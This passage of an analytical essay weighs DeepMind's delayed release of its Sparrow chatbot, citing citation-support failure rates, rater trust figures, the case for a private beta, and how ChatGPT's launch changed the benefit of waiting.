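But a delay of a few months would not have solved the problem. Among replies with evidence, 29% of prompted Chinchilla's and 22% of Sparrow's failed the supported-and-plausible test, so all of Sparrow's training removed about a quarter of the failures. In 2026, an audit of ten chatbots with web search still found that 30.6% of citations did not support their claims. The measures differ, but a company that insisted on nearly perfect support would probably have waited years to release a chatbot.

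Better citations also wouldn't have dealt with the flaws Irving named. Sparrow's search results made some rule-breaking replies more convincing, so DeepMind might have had to restrict search on medical and legal questions while improving citations elsewhere.

DeepMind had tested Sparrow on paid participants, who saw the evidence and had a reason to consider it. Besides giving more time for training, a private beta could have shown what people ask when nobody is paying them, whether they look at the evidence, and whether it makes them trust false answers. Raters found Sparrow trustworthy or very trustworthy in 69% of conversations, compared with 54% for the version without search. Some of that extra trust was deserved, since Sparrow was right more often, but the test didn't measure how people treated its wrong answers.

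A beta also limits the damage while developers learn. Suppose that 20% of answers are wrong, roughly the share that Sparrow's developers did not rate true or mostly true. If a thousand users each asked 20 questions, they would receive 4,000 wrong answers, enough for the developers to study. A public launch with a million such users would produce 4 million, and the developers would learn little from most of the additional errors.

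However, once OpenAI had released ChatGPT, holding Sparrow back no longer kept the public away from unreliable chatbots. People could use ChatGPT instead, which showed no sources at the time. The delay therefore protected people only if Sparrow would have done more harm than ChatGPT, and nobody has published a direct comparison of the two.
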